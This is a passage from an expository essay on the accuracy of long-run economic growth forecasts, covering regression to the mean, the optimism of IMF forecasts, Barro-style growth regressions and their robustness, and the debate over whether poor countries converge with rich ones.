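Pritchett and Summers were right that China would slow down a great deal. Their fuller forecast was about 0.7 percentage points too low for both China and India, while the OECD's has so far been 0.8 points too high for China and 1.8 too high for India. Over the longer run, Pritchett and Summers were therefore slightly closer than the consensus for China and clearly closer for India. Over the first five years, however, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was closer. Its forecast was almost exactly right for China and a point too low for India. Their forecast for India, if applied to those five years, was nearly two points too low.

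Their success is less impressive than it looks, because they published several forecasts, and the simpler one and those that allowed for country size did worse. And India's growth came close to their best forecast only because its income per head fell by nearly 7 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic. Still, a regression on past decades includes the average bad luck of those decades, whereas most forecasters assume none.

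The official figures may also be too high. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) estimates that the Chinese economy grew by 2.5 to 3 per cent in 2025, about half the official rate. OSW, a Polish research institute, cites a Bank of Finland model that puts that year's growth at just under 4 per cent. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) concludes that China has overstated its growth since 2021, but its conclusion about earlier years is less certain. If China overstated growth by two percentage points a year from 2021 to 2023, average growth for the decade was about 5.1 per cent, and the fuller forecast was almost exactly right.

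The dispute over India is sharper. Anand, Felman and Subramanian (2026), in *India's 20 years of GDP misestimation*, argue that India boomed in the early 2000s and then slowed down, rather than growing steadily as the official figures showed. According to The Wire's *New Report by Economists Reveals That India Overestimated Its Annual Economic Growth* (2026), they think official growth was too low by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year from 2005 to 2011 and too high by up to 2 points from 2012 to 2023. If they are right, growth regressed to the mean much more than the official data show, and even the forecast of 4.2 per cent was too high. The Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister (EAC-PM, 2026) replied that their estimates are biased and that the correlations behind them are indistinguishable from noise.

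It is too early to judge the forecast of 3.3 per cent growth for China from 2023 to 2033. Official growth per head was 5.1 per cent in 2024. For 2026, the IMF forecast total growth of 4.5 per cent and Rhodium forecast 1 to 2.5 per cent, according to The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025 half of official target*. The 3.3 per cent forecast would look too low on the IMF's figure and too high on Rhodium's.

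### Accelerations and collapses

Growth in poor countries more often changes suddenly than regresses gradually to the mean. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for the next 22 years. Pritchett and Summers write that nobody in 1980 was predicting the slowdown, and they suspect that almost any standard method would have rated it extremely improbable.

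Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for sudden rises in growth in 106 countries between 1957 and 1992. A rise counted if growth per head increased by at least two percentage points, to at least 3.5 per cent a year, and stayed there for eight years. Income also had to pass its previous peak, which ruled out simple recoveries. They found 83 accelerations, so a typical country had about a one-in-four chance of one in any decade. Growth rose by 4.7 points on average. Africa had 20 of the accelerations, more than any other region, although African countries had the lowest chance of one in any given year.

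Most of these accelerations did not follow the political changes or economic reforms that economists would expect to cause them, and most reforms did not lead to an acceleration. Of the 69 accelerations that could be tracked for another decade, 37 were followed by growth of at least 2 per cent a year, 16 by slower growth, and 16 by a fall in income per head.

Jones and Olken (2007), in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, found that of 125 countries, 90 per cent had grown faster than the United States in at least one ten-year period and 94 per cent had grown more slowly in at least one. They also found 73 abrupt breaks in growth, 43 of them downward. Extra capital explained only 7 per cent of the average acceleration, which is further evidence against forecasting growth from investment. Accelerations came with a large expansion of trade, while collapses came with falling investment, higher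 inflation and sometimes war, so a forecaster can't find the warning signs of a collapse by reversing the causes of an acceleration.

Very fast growth seldom lasts. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per head grew by more than 6 per cent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and their method could not detect episodes shorter than eight. Seven were still under way when their data ended. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 ended in a slowdown, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1 per cent. China's episode was the longest on record, at 33 years by 2010.

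These breaks affect both a forecast's central estimate and its range. Suppose a country has a four-in-five chance of growing by about 4 per cent a year over the next decade and a one-in-five chance of a collapse in which its income shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Its expected growth is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1, or 3 per cent a year. A forecaster who leaves out the collapse will predict 4 per cent, perhaps with a range of 3 to 5. That forecast is one percentage point too high on average, and the outcome falls outside the range at least one time in five.

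Even researchers who study regression to the mean can give too narrow a range for a country's future growth. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, estimate that a country which grew by 6 per cent a year in one decade should expect 3.1 per cent in the next, with a 95 per cent probability of between 2.7 and 3.5. But that range reflects only uncertainty about the average for such countries, and a single country can end up far from that average. Pritchett and Summers put the typical error of their 20-year regression at 1.6 percentage points, which implies a range of roughly 0 to 6 per cent for a single country.

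### Why official forecasts run high

Official forecasters allow for some regression to the mean, but not enough. In the IMF's October 2013 forecasts for 185 countries, each extra percentage point of growth in 2003–12 went with an extra 0.48 points in the forecast for 2014–18. Pritchett and Summers found that over comparable earlier periods, each extra point of past growth went with only 0.26 extra points of actual later growth. IMF forecasters were therefore giving past growth nearly twice the weight that the historical record supported.

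Ho and Mauro examined 308 long-range growth projections that IMF and World Bank staff made for 70 poor countries between 2006 and 2013. For a country that had grown by 2.4 per cent a year, the sample average, the typical ten-year forecast was 3.1 per cent. A forecast based on regression to the mean was 2.0 per cent. Extrapolating past growth explains only a small part of the gap, because for a country that had not grown at all, the staff forecast was still 0.9 points higher than the one based on regression to the mean. The staff expected strong growth to continue and weak growth to recover to a rate above the average.

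That gap of 1.1 points is between a forecast and a statistical rule, and forecasts exceeded actual growth by less than that. Ho and Mauro found that the IMF's forecasts from 1990 to 2007 were about right for the current year and a third of a point too high three to five years ahead. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021), an IMF staff study of 2004 to 2017, put the median error at about half a point for the same horizon, even after leaving out 2009. For close to half of all countries, the country's own past average would have been more accurate at that horizon than the IMF's forecast. Forecasts for developing Asia, however, were often too low.

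The forecasts that looked furthest ahead were the most biased. Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara (2019), in *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, examined surveys of professional forecasters covering 38 countries and about 90 per cent of world GDP. In every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, global growth was lower than forecasters had expected ten years earlier, by 1.2 percentage points on average. All of those years came during or after the global financial crisis, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to eleven separate ones.

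Incentives may be one reason forecasts are too optimistic. A high growth forecast makes a country's debt look affordable, which suits governments that want to borrow and lenders that want to lend. In an example from Ho and Mauro's *Prognosis* (2015), growth one percentage point lower than expected raises government debt from 50 per cent of GDP to more than 70 per cent in ten years and more than 120 per cent in twenty. Ho and Mauro also found that IMF forecasts were about half a percentage point more optimistic for countries about to enter an IMF lending programme.

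The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Some of those programmes failed because governments did not carry out promised policies, which would lower growth even if the forecast had been honest. Celasun and colleagues found that four to five years ahead, forecasts were about as biased for programme countries as for other emerging and poor countries. Ho and Mauro found that forecasts from the OECD and from surveys of private economists, who had no loans to justify, were too optimistic by a similar amount when compared with the same statistical rule.

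Forecasters' incentive to produce forecasts they can defend may matter more. If a country has grown fast and its schools, institutions and policies are unchanged, a forecaster who predicts a slowdown has to explain it, and "we don't know why or when" is not persuasive. If a country has just been through a civil war, few forecasters will include another one in their central estimate. Both habits push forecasts up, without anyone intending to mislead.

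### The case of Denmark

Some long-range forecasts would have been very accurate. Pritchett and Summers start with Denmark's income per head before and during the First World War, $3,891 in 1990 international dollars, and extend its 1890 to 1916 growth rate of 1.9 per cent a year for 94 years. This gives $23,212 in 2010, 1.3 per cent below the actual figure of $23,513.

Some of this precision is luck. With a growth rate of 1.8 per cent, the forecast would have been 10 per cent too low. The paper's text dates the starting income to 1910, but its formula uses 1916. If 1910 is correct, the rate should be applied for 100 years, and the forecast would be 11 per cent too high. But an error of 10 per cent after a century is still very small, about 0.1 percentage points a year.

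The example is consistent with regression to the mean, because Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate of about 2 per cent. Extrapolating its past growth and assuming a return to the average give nearly the same forecast, so the example cannot show which method is better. East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014) calls it a red herring for a different reason. Unlike China or India, Denmark had little catching up to do, because it was already rich in 1910. Its income per head was three quarters of the American level then and 80 per cent of it 94 years later.

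It is also a case chosen with hindsight, because the countries that economists now call leading economies are the ones that kept growing. In 1890, Argentina's income per head was about the same as France's or Germany's and well above Sweden's or Norway's, but Argentina later fell behind all four.

Still, rich countries seem easier to forecast, mainly because they have fewer bad years. Pritchett and Summers report that rich countries grew in 84 per cent of years, by 3.9 per cent on average, and shrank by 2.3 per cent in the others. Countries with incomes between $2,000 and $5,000 grew faster when they grew, by 5.4 per cent, but they shrank in a third of years, by 4.8 per cent. Average growth works out at about 2.9 per cent for the rich countries and 1.9 per cent for the poorer ones.

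Forecasts can therefore be accurate even when the correlation between decades is low. If every rich country grows at between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent a year, their ranking can change completely from one decade to the next, while a forecast of 2 per cent is never off by more than half a percentage point. For forecasting growth in the United States, the steadiness of that common rate matters more than the ranking.

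Regression to the mean cannot show whether the common rate itself will change, as it has before worldwide. In Ho and Mauro's regressions, a country that grew by 2 per cent a year in the 1970s could expect about 1.0 per cent in the 1980s, while one that grew at the same rate in the 1990s could expect about 2.7 per cent in the 2000s. The highest AI forecasts predict a far larger rise than this, in the most advanced economies as well as elsewhere. Kose and colleagues suggest that forecasters may be unable to project the effects of major technological changes, because such changes are rare and affect the whole economy only gradually. The growth record does suggest, though, that a few years of unusually fast or slow productivity growth would be weak evidence about the following decade.

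## Growth regressions and how far their results held

If a country's past growth is a poor guide to its future growth, a forecaster can try to predict growth from the country's other characteristics, such as its schools, government and politics. A growth regression does this with a statistical equation that relates the growth rates of many countries to their characteristics. Barro's *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries* (1991) set the pattern for most later studies.

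### The equation

Barro's main equation, for 98 countries from 1960 to 1985, was

growth = c − 0.0075 × income + 0.0305 × secondary schooling + 0.0250 × primary schooling − 0.12 × government consumption − 0.014 × price distortion − a × coups − b × assassinations

Growth is the average yearly growth of GDP per head, as a decimal, so 0.02 means 2 per cent. The constant c is the same for every country. Income is GDP per head in 1960, in thousands of 1980 dollars. The schooling terms are enrolment rates in 1960, the number of pupils divided by the number of children of that age. Government consumption is a share of GDP and excludes education and defence. Price distortion is how far the price of investment goods, such as machinery, differed from the average for all countries. The last two terms are revolutions and coups per year and political assassinations per million people. Both a and b are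 positive, so countries with more political violence grew more slowly.

The number in front of each characteristic, its coefficient, applies to countries that are alike in everything else in the equation. If two such countries had primary enrolment of 90 and 60 per cent, the first should have grown 0.75 percentage points a year faster (0.025 × 0.3). An extra $1,000 of income in 1960 was associated with growth 0.75 points a year slower.

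Real countries differ in many ways at once, so a computer estimates all the coefficients together. It chooses the ones that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the growth rates the equation gives and the actual ones. It also gives each coefficient a standard error, the typical amount by which chance would throw the estimate off. The standard error for income is 0.0012, about a sixth of the coefficient, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the result. Economists usually call a coefficient statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

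Income in 1960 and later growth were almost unrelated across the 98 countries, with a correlation of 0.09. After allowing for schooling and the other characteristics, the correlation was −0.74. Poor countries tended to grow faster than rich ones with as much schooling, but most poor countries had much less.

Barro compared the growth rates the equation gave with the actual rates for several countries whose schooling in 1960 was unusually high or low for their income.

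| Country | Growth according to the equation | Actual growth, 1960–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Taiwan | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| South Korea | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Senegal | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Ethiopia | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Sudan | −0.3% | −0.8% |

This is much better than Rosenstein-Rodan's projections for East Asia, but the two are not comparable. Barro estimated his coefficients from these same countries and years, and his equation includes coups and government spending during the period, which nobody could have known in 1960. A fair test of the equation as a forecast would use data that played no part in building it, which economists call an out-of-sample test.

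The equation also overpredicted growth in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America by about one percentage point a year. When Barro added a term for each region, the coefficient on secondary schooling fell from 0.0305 to 0.0133. The estimated effect of schooling therefore depended heavily on which other variables the equation included.

### Explaining, advising and projecting

Economists used these equations to explain why some countries had grown slowly. In *The Economic Tragedy of the XXth Century*, Artadi and Sala-i-Martin (2003) asked how much faster Africa would have grown from 1960 to 2000 if it had had the characteristics of rich OECD countries. For each characteristic, they multiplied the gap between Africa and the OECD by that characteristic's coefficient.

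| Characteristic | Africa | OECD | Growth lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy in 1960 (years) | 42 | 68 | 2.07 points |
| Primary enrolment in 1960 | 42% | 97% | 1.47 points |
| Malaria prevalence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.25 points |
| Share of land in the tropics | 85% | 3% | 1.21 points |
| Openness to trade (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.67 points |
| Ethnic and linguistic division (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.52 points |
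| Price of investment goods (index) | 123 | 70 | 0.44 points |
| Government consumption, share of GDP | 16% | 7% | 0.40 points |

The losses add up to 8.0 points a year. Africa actually grew by 0.9 per cent a year, so with all eight OECD values it would have grown by almost 9 per cent a year for forty years, faster than South Korea did between 1965 and 1990. Few countries, if any, combined African incomes with OECD values on all eight, so the total applies to a kind of country that the data hardly cover. Artadi and Sala-i-Martin did not add up the losses, but they used the coefficients to argue that Africa's growth prospects for the next three to four decades were brighter than in the 1960s because school enrolment had risen.

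Economists also used the same arithmetic to advise governments. In 2001 the World Bank researchers Paul Collier and David Dollar used an unpublished growth regression by Easterly to estimate that policy reform in developing countries would raise growth enough to halve world poverty. In *National Policies and Economic Growth* (2003), Easterly called the claim "audacious" and joked that growth regressions, like firearms, are dangerous to leave lying around.

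### Which results were robust?

Economic theory does not determine which characteristics belong in the equation, so researchers could try many combinations and publish the ones that gave statistically significant results. A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to the combination. Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, used extreme bounds analysis to test whether the published results were robust.

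They always included four characteristics: initial income, investment, secondary enrolment and population growth. To test another characteristic, such as inflation, they added it to the equation with up to three more from a pool of candidates, and repeated this for every possible combination. For each regression they calculated the tested characteristic's coefficient plus and minus two standard errors. The lowest and highest of these values across all the regressions were the extreme bounds. A characteristic was robust only if both bounds were on the same side of zero, so it failed if the range from even one regression included zero.

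Almost none of the results held up. The main exception was investment as a share of GDP, which had a robust positive link to growth. But this did not vindicate the financing gap model. Investment and growth can be correlated over the same decades because fast growth encourages firms to invest, and Easterly had found that a year's investment was little help in predicting the next year's growth.

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, argued that the test was too strict for almost anything to pass. He collected 63 characteristics, nearly all of which had been significant in at least one earlier regression. Every equation included three of them, the 1960 levels of income, life expectancy and primary enrolment. He first set investment aside and tested each of the other 59 with every possible trio of the remaining 58, which took 30,856 regressions per characteristic. He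 then repeated the exercise with investment in every equation.

Only one of the 59 characteristics, the Confucian share of the population, passed the extreme bounds test. Sala-i-Martin noted that this share is zero in most countries, so it mainly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Income in 1960 failed the test, although it was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions.

He therefore looked at the whole distribution of estimates for each characteristic and calculated the share that lay on one side of zero, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better. If the share was above 95 per cent, he counted the characteristic as strongly related to growth. Of the 59 characteristics, 21 passed this test, including the rule of law, investment in equipment and the number of years a country had been open to trade. Inflation, most measures of government spending and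 most measures of financial development did not.

His results also show what happened to the characteristics in Barro's equation. The table leaves out price distortion, which he measured differently.

| Characteristic | Regressions in which it was significant | Weighted share on one side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Income in 1960 | 99.98% | over 99.9% |
| Primary enrolment in 1960 | 48% | 99.2% |
| Revolutions and coups | 3% | 99.5% |
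| Government consumption | 36% | 86.8% |
| Political assassinations | 0.02% | 69.7% |
| Secondary enrolment | 2% | 64.9% |

Coups passed even though they were significant in only 3 per cent of regressions, because a few regressions that fitted well received nearly all the weight. When every regression counts equally, the share for coups drops to 70 per cent, and six of the 21 characteristics that passed fall below the 95 per cent mark. Even if none of the 59 characteristics were related to growth, roughly six would pass by chance, since an estimate can fall on either side of zero. In fact 21 passed, but most of the 59 were tested because they had already looked significant in much the same data.

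The next method was Bayesian model averaging, which treats every combination of characteristics as a possible model of growth. Each model gets a higher probability if it fits the data well and a lower one if it uses many characteristics. The probability that a characteristic matters is the sum of the probabilities of the models that include it. If three models had probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and schooling appeared in the first and last, schooling would have a probability of 70 per cent.

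Sala-i-Martin, Gernot Doppelhofer and Ronald Miller applied this method to 67 characteristics in 88 countries. These can be combined into about 150 billion billion models, so they examined a sample. They gave each characteristic a starting probability of about 10 per cent of belonging in the model and counted it as robust if the data raised that probability. Eighteen characteristics were robust, and the evidence was especially strong for primary schooling, the price of investment goods and initial income. Artadi and Sala-i-Martin took their coefficients for Africa from this study.

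Antonio Ciccone and Marek Jarociński then showed that the list depended on which income figures a researcher used. The Penn World Table, a standard source, adjusts incomes for price differences between countries, and its compilers revise it every few years. Each revision substantially changed the list of characteristics that seemed to matter for growth from 1960 to 1996. Switching to World Bank figures for a later period changed it too. Even small revisions could do this. By Barro's arithmetic, correcting a 10 per cent error in a country's starting income changes its measured growth over 25 years by 0.4 percentage points a year, about a fifth of the typical spread between countries. Ciccone and Jarociński found that results changed less when researchers started with firmer views about which characteristics might matter.

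Unusual countries can also change which characteristics are significant. Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, reanalysed Sala-i-Martin's data with methods that give outliers less influence and found a different set.

### Policies and extreme cases

Outliers matter most for policy, because a few governments have had policies far worse than the rest. Easterly's 2003 paper used five-year averages for 88 countries from 1960 to 2000 and six measures of policy:

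- inflation
- the government's budget balance
- the size of the financial system relative to GDP
- trade relative to GDP
- how overvalued the currency was
- the black market premium, meaning how much more a dollar cost on the black market than at the official rate

At first the policies seemed to matter a great deal. Improving all six by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, was associated with growth 3 percentage points faster, a very large gain for a poor country. But a few extreme cases had inflated the standard deviations, which were 5 per cent of GDP for the budget balance and 45 per cent for trade.

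Easterly then dropped every observation in which any policy was extreme, such as inflation above 35 per cent or a budget deficit above 12 per cent of GDP. That left 193 of the 422 observations. The six policies were no longer statistically significant, individually or jointly, and they accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in growth, down from 18 per cent.

The test shows that the evidence for large gains came from countries in or near economic chaos. Easterly suggested that growth is much easier to destroy than to create. Moderate policies may still have an effect. The coefficient on inflation was larger in the smaller sample, at −0.064 instead of −0.018, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Easterly pointed out that a narrower range of policies would be expected to weaken the statistical evidence anyway. A government with 15 per cent inflation can learn very little from the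 test about what it would gain by reducing inflation to 5 per cent.

*A non-linear sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2000) supports this reading. It repeated Levine and Renelt's exercise but allowed a policy's effect to vary with the policy's size instead of assuming a straight-line relationship. With this change, distortions of inflation and the exchange rate had a robust negative effect on growth.

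### Prediction and cause

Even a robust coefficient may not measure a characteristic's effect on growth, partly because there are so many possible causes. According to the economist Minier, there may be more candidate characteristics than countries. An equation with as many characteristics as countries can match every growth rate exactly, even if the characteristics are random numbers, so a good fit proves little. A researcher who uses fewer characteristics has to choose which to leave out, and the coefficients depend on that choice.

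Growth can also affect the variables used to explain it. Barro thought coups were linked to slow growth because instability makes property less secure and so discourages investment, but he acknowledged that slow growth might instead cause political unrest. Sala-i-Martin left out a measure of corruption because it dated from 1985, when corruption might have been a result of poor growth since 1960.

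The problem is worse for policies, because governments choose them partly in response to how the economy is doing. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, made this objection in a paper arguing that we learn nothing from regressing growth on policy. Suppose governments subsidise industry most heavily where private firms invest least. Countries with large subsidies will then tend to grow slowly even if every subsidy helps, just as people who take medicine are less healthy on average than people who don't.

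Finally, the equation assumes that a given change has the same effect in every country. William Brock and Steven Durlauf questioned whether countries as different as those in a typical growth regression can share one equation. If more schooling raised growth by two percentage points in half the countries and did nothing in the rest, a regression would give an estimate of about one point, which is wrong for every country. Adding more countries would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

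Easterly got different results when he compared countries with each other and when he looked at changes within a country over time. A country whose financial system was larger by 25 per cent of GDP grew about 0.65 percentage points a year faster than others, but when a country's own financial system grew by that much, its growth was about 1.4 points lower. One possible reason is that central banks expand the money supply during recessions. Budget balances mattered only in the comparison between countries, and trade only in the changes within them. A government considering a reform needs to know about changes within its own country, and the six policies left 87 per cent of the variation in growth within countries unexplained.

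An equation can predict well without identifying any cause. Pritchett and Summers's forecast for China depended only on a regular pattern continuing, so it would not have helped a Chinese official who wanted to prevent the slowdown.

Identifying a cause of growth does not always help to predict growth. Changes in export prices, for example, affected growth in the 1980s. A small country's growth cannot have caused those changes, but a forecaster would have had to predict the prices of copper, coffee and oil first.

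Economists need to know what causes growth to give advice about reform, but not to forecast the next decade's growth. Estimates of what AI will add to growth are causal claims, so a good record of predicting American growth would not be enough to establish them.

### A kinder verdict on reform

By about 2000, many economists thought market-oriented reforms had failed. Governments in Africa and Latin America had adopted policies that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank recommended, yet income per head had barely grown for two decades. Francisco Rodríguez and Rodrik had also overturned four prominent findings that linked better policies to growth, using new data or equally plausible equations.

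Easterly's *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019) reconsidered the question with data up to 2015 and found that much of the reform had come after economists had given up on it. About 40 per cent of countries had inflation above 20 per cent in 1995, but only about 5 per cent did by 2015.

He divided countries into two groups according to their policies from 1980 to 1998. The 92 countries with at least one extremely bad policy grew by 0.7 per cent a year in that period and by 2.1 per cent a year from 1999 to 2015. Growth in the other 52 countries fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per cent. Some of this would have happened anyway, because growth regresses to the mean. But the regressions on past growth suggest that between a fifth and two fifths of a gap in growth lasts into the next period, which would have left the first group 0.3 to 0.6 points behind. Instead it grew 0.4 points faster than the second.

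Easterly also estimated how growth changed within a country as its policies changed, controlling for events that affected all countries in the same year. Extreme inflation, a black market premium above 40 per cent, severe overvaluation and very low trade were each linked to growth one to three percentage points lower. Moderately bad policies in most cases had no robust link to lower growth, in line with his 2003 result. He then calculated how much of the recovery in growth the decline in bad policies could account for. The equation accounted for 1.3 points of Africa's 1.8-point rise in growth and slightly more than the whole improvement in Latin America.

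He did not claim that reform caused the recovery, since faster growth may also have made better policies easier to adopt. The calculation is also not a forecast, because its coefficients came from a period that included the recovery. But it weakens the argument that reform must have failed because growth did not follow. Economists who concluded this in 2000 were judging unfinished reforms by a few years of growth.

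### What the defenders kept

Sala-i-Martin replied to the pessimists that a test may be at fault if nearly every variable fails it. Investment was significant in 97 per cent of his regressions, life expectancy in 96 per cent and initial income in almost all. Barro also found the main relationships again as more data became available. *Determinants of Economic Growth* examined about 100 countries from 1960 to 1990 and found that poorer countries grew faster for given levels of schooling, health and government policy, and that growth was higher where the rule of law was stronger and inflation was lower. *Human capital and growth in cross-country regressions* (Barro, 1999) extended the data to 1995, and both the advantage of starting poor and the benefit of schooling remained.

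The benefit of schooling is less stable than it looks, however, because the measure changed from enrolment in primary and secondary schools in 1991 to men's years of secondary and higher education in 1999, when women's schooling had no significant link to growth. The population's average years of secondary schooling were significant in only 3 per cent of Sala-i-Martin's regressions. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that better-educated countries tend to grow faster, but could not say how much an extra year of school would raise growth.

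Barro's later studies are also weaker confirmation than they seem. The 1999 study covers 35 years, 25 of which were already in his first study, and many of the countries are the same, so the three studies are far from independent tests.

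## Whether poor countries catch up, and why the answer kept changing

Barro found in 1991 that poor countries grew faster than rich ones only after he controlled for schooling and other characteristics. This became the standard view for about two decades, and it meant that forecasters could not expect a country to grow fast just because it was poor. Newer data then showed poor countries growing faster even without those controls, though the newest data may be reversing that result.

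### What convergence means

Convergence is the tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones. It is unconditional, or absolute, if poorer countries grow faster on average than richer ones, whatever else differs between them. It is conditional if poorer countries grow faster than richer ones that are alike in other respects, such as saving, schooling and institutions. A convergence club is a group of similar countries that converge with one another while countries outside the group do not.

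The reason to expect catch-up is the diminishing returns in Solow's model. Suppose two countries have the same technology and constant populations, save 20 per cent of their income and lose 5 per cent of their machines to wear each year. The rich country's machines are worth four years of output, so replacing the worn-out ones takes all its saving, and its output stays constant. The poor country has one eighth as many machines per worker. By the cube-root formula it produces half as much per worker, so its machines are worth one year of output. Its saving adds 20 per cent to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5 per cent, so the stock grows by 15 per cent and output by about 5 per cent. Growth slows as the poor country gets richer, and near the end about 3.3 per cent of the remaining gap closes each year.

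If the poor country saved only 5 per cent of its income, its saving would just replace worn-out machines, and it would stay half as rich for ever. The model therefore predicts only conditional convergence, in which each country approaches its own steady state, an income level that depends on its saving, population growth and technology. Unconditional convergence follows only if steady states are similar.

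The standard test is a regression across countries:

growth = a + β × log(income at the start)

Growth is the yearly rate, in per cent, over the following decade or more. A negative β means convergence. A country half as rich as another has a log income 0.69 lower, so with a β of −1 it would grow 0.69 percentage points a year faster. To test for conditional convergence, economists add other country characteristics to the equation, as Barro did.

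A negative β does not guarantee that incomes become more equal. If two countries with incomes of $2,000 and $4,000 swap places over twenty years, the initially poorer one has grown faster, but the gap is as wide as before. This is another case of Galton's regression to the mean. Economists therefore also check whether the spread of incomes across countries is shrinking, which they call sigma-convergence.

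### From catch-up to divergence

*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) traces the debate to the economist William Baumol, who in 1986 compared 16 countries with productivity records going back to 1870 and found that those that started least productive had grown fastest. Bradford De Long replied in 1988 that Baumol's sample consisted of countries that had since become rich, which almost guaranteed convergence. Japan was poor in 1870 and was in the sample only because it later grew fast. Argentina started richer than Japan but was left out because it grew slowly. When De Long instead chose countries by their income in 1870, which brought in Argentina, Chile, Portugal and Spain among others, the evidence for convergence became much weaker.

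Barro's sample included many countries that had stayed poor, and it showed no unconditional catch-up. In 1992 Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil explained this within Solow's model by treating schooling as a second kind of capital. Countries that invested little in machines and schools had low steady states, and after allowing for this, poorer countries did grow faster. Adding schooling also slows the catch-up that the model predicts. If schooling counts as much as machines in the example above, the gap closes by 1.7 per cent a year instead of 3.3. Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated about 2 per cent in the same year, which would halve a gap in 35 years.

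Conditional convergence was of limited use to a poor country. In a 2018 Center for Global Development post, *Everything You Know about Cross-Country Convergence Is (Now) Wrong*, Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian called the comparison it rests on absurd, since Bangladesh cannot become Belgium overnight.

In "Divergence, Big Time" (1997), Lant Pritchett estimated that the ratio between the incomes of the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold from 1870 to 1990, or 1.3 per cent a year. Few poor countries have income estimates for 1870, so Pritchett reasoned that their incomes could not have been lower than people need to survive, which limits how wide the gap could have been at the start.

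Economists then built theories to fit the pattern. In AK models, output rises in proportion to capital, without diminishing returns, so a country's growth need not slow as it gets richer. In poverty-trap models, a country below some income threshold cannot save or invest enough to grow. Both kinds of model can explain why poor countries fail to catch up, and some versions predict that the gap will keep growing.

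### The verdict reverses

The gap between the United States and India had already begun to close. American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017, according to *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021). Many other poor countries were catching up too. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian had reported in 2018 that 65 per cent of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990 had since grown faster than the average rich country. Among 62 middle-income countries the share was 82 per cent.

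In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) estimated β separately for each decade. Their data cover up to 160 countries and leave out very small ones and those that depend almost entirely on natural resources. The last column below converts β into how much faster or slower a country grows each year than one twice as rich.

| Decade | β | Growth of the poorer country |
|---|---|---|
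| 1960s | +0.53 | 0.37 points slower |
| 1970s | −0.08 | 0.05 points faster |
| 1980s | +0.11 | 0.07 points slower |
| 1990s | −0.13 | 0.09 points faster |
| 2000s | −0.65 | 0.45 points faster |
| 2007–17 | −0.76 | 0.53 points faster |

The convergence estimates for the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s are too small to distinguish from zero. From 2000 there is clear unconditional convergence. It remains when Kremer and colleagues drop any one region, and it is stronger without sub-Saharan Africa.

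Economists disagree about how much of this convergence came from faster growth in poor countries. Patel and colleagues think most of it did, while Kremer and colleagues give more weight to the slowdown in rich countries. A tutorial that reproduces the Kremer study and shares its title, *Converging to Convergence*, contains figures that help reconcile the two views. Between the decade starting in 1985 and the decade starting in 2000, average growth rose from 0.5 to 3.3 per cent a year in the poorest quarter of countries and fell from 1.8 to 1.3 per cent in the richest quarter. In the decade from 2007, which included the financial crisis, it fell to 3.0 per cent in the poorest quarter and 0.3 per cent in the richest. Faster growth in poor countries therefore started the convergence, and slower growth in rich countries later strengthened it.

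Other established patterns broke down in the same years. From 1965 to 1995 the richest 40 per cent of countries formed a "convergence club", converging strongly with one another while the world as a whole did not. After 1995 the pattern reversed. Economists had also warned of a "middle-income trap", in which countries stall after escaping poverty, but Patel and colleagues found that middle-income countries had grown faster than both rich and poor ones since the mid-1980s. They also found that growth in developing countries had become steadier and more persistent, which weakens the 1993 finding that growth in one decade is a poor predictor of growth in the next.

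Convergence was slow, however. Patel and colleagues estimated that from 2000 to 2019 the average developing country closed about 0.4 per cent of the gap with its steady state each year. At that rate, closing half the gap would take 170 years. The spread of incomes across countries hardly narrowed.

### How the two kinds of convergence came together

If conditional convergence held throughout, something must have changed in the characteristics that economists had been allowing for. Kremer and colleagues examined this with an exact piece of arithmetic. Let β be the convergence coefficient without any other characteristic in the equation and β* the coefficient with one added. Then

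β − β* = δ × λ

where δ is how much the characteristic rises with income across countries, and λ is how much faster countries with more of it grow, among countries with the same income. They call δ the correlate-income slope and λ the growth-correlate slope.

One example is democracy, scored from −10 (dictatorship) to 10 (full democracy). In 1985, a country one log unit richer than another (2.7 times as rich) scored 0.494 standard deviations higher on average. Each standard deviation of democracy was associated with growth 0.891 points a year faster over the next decade. A comparison by income alone therefore included 0.494 × 0.891 = 0.440 points of annual growth associated with the richer country's democracy. The unconditional β was +0.328, which is divergence. Subtracting 0.440 gives a β* of −0.11, which is weak convergence among equally democratic countries.

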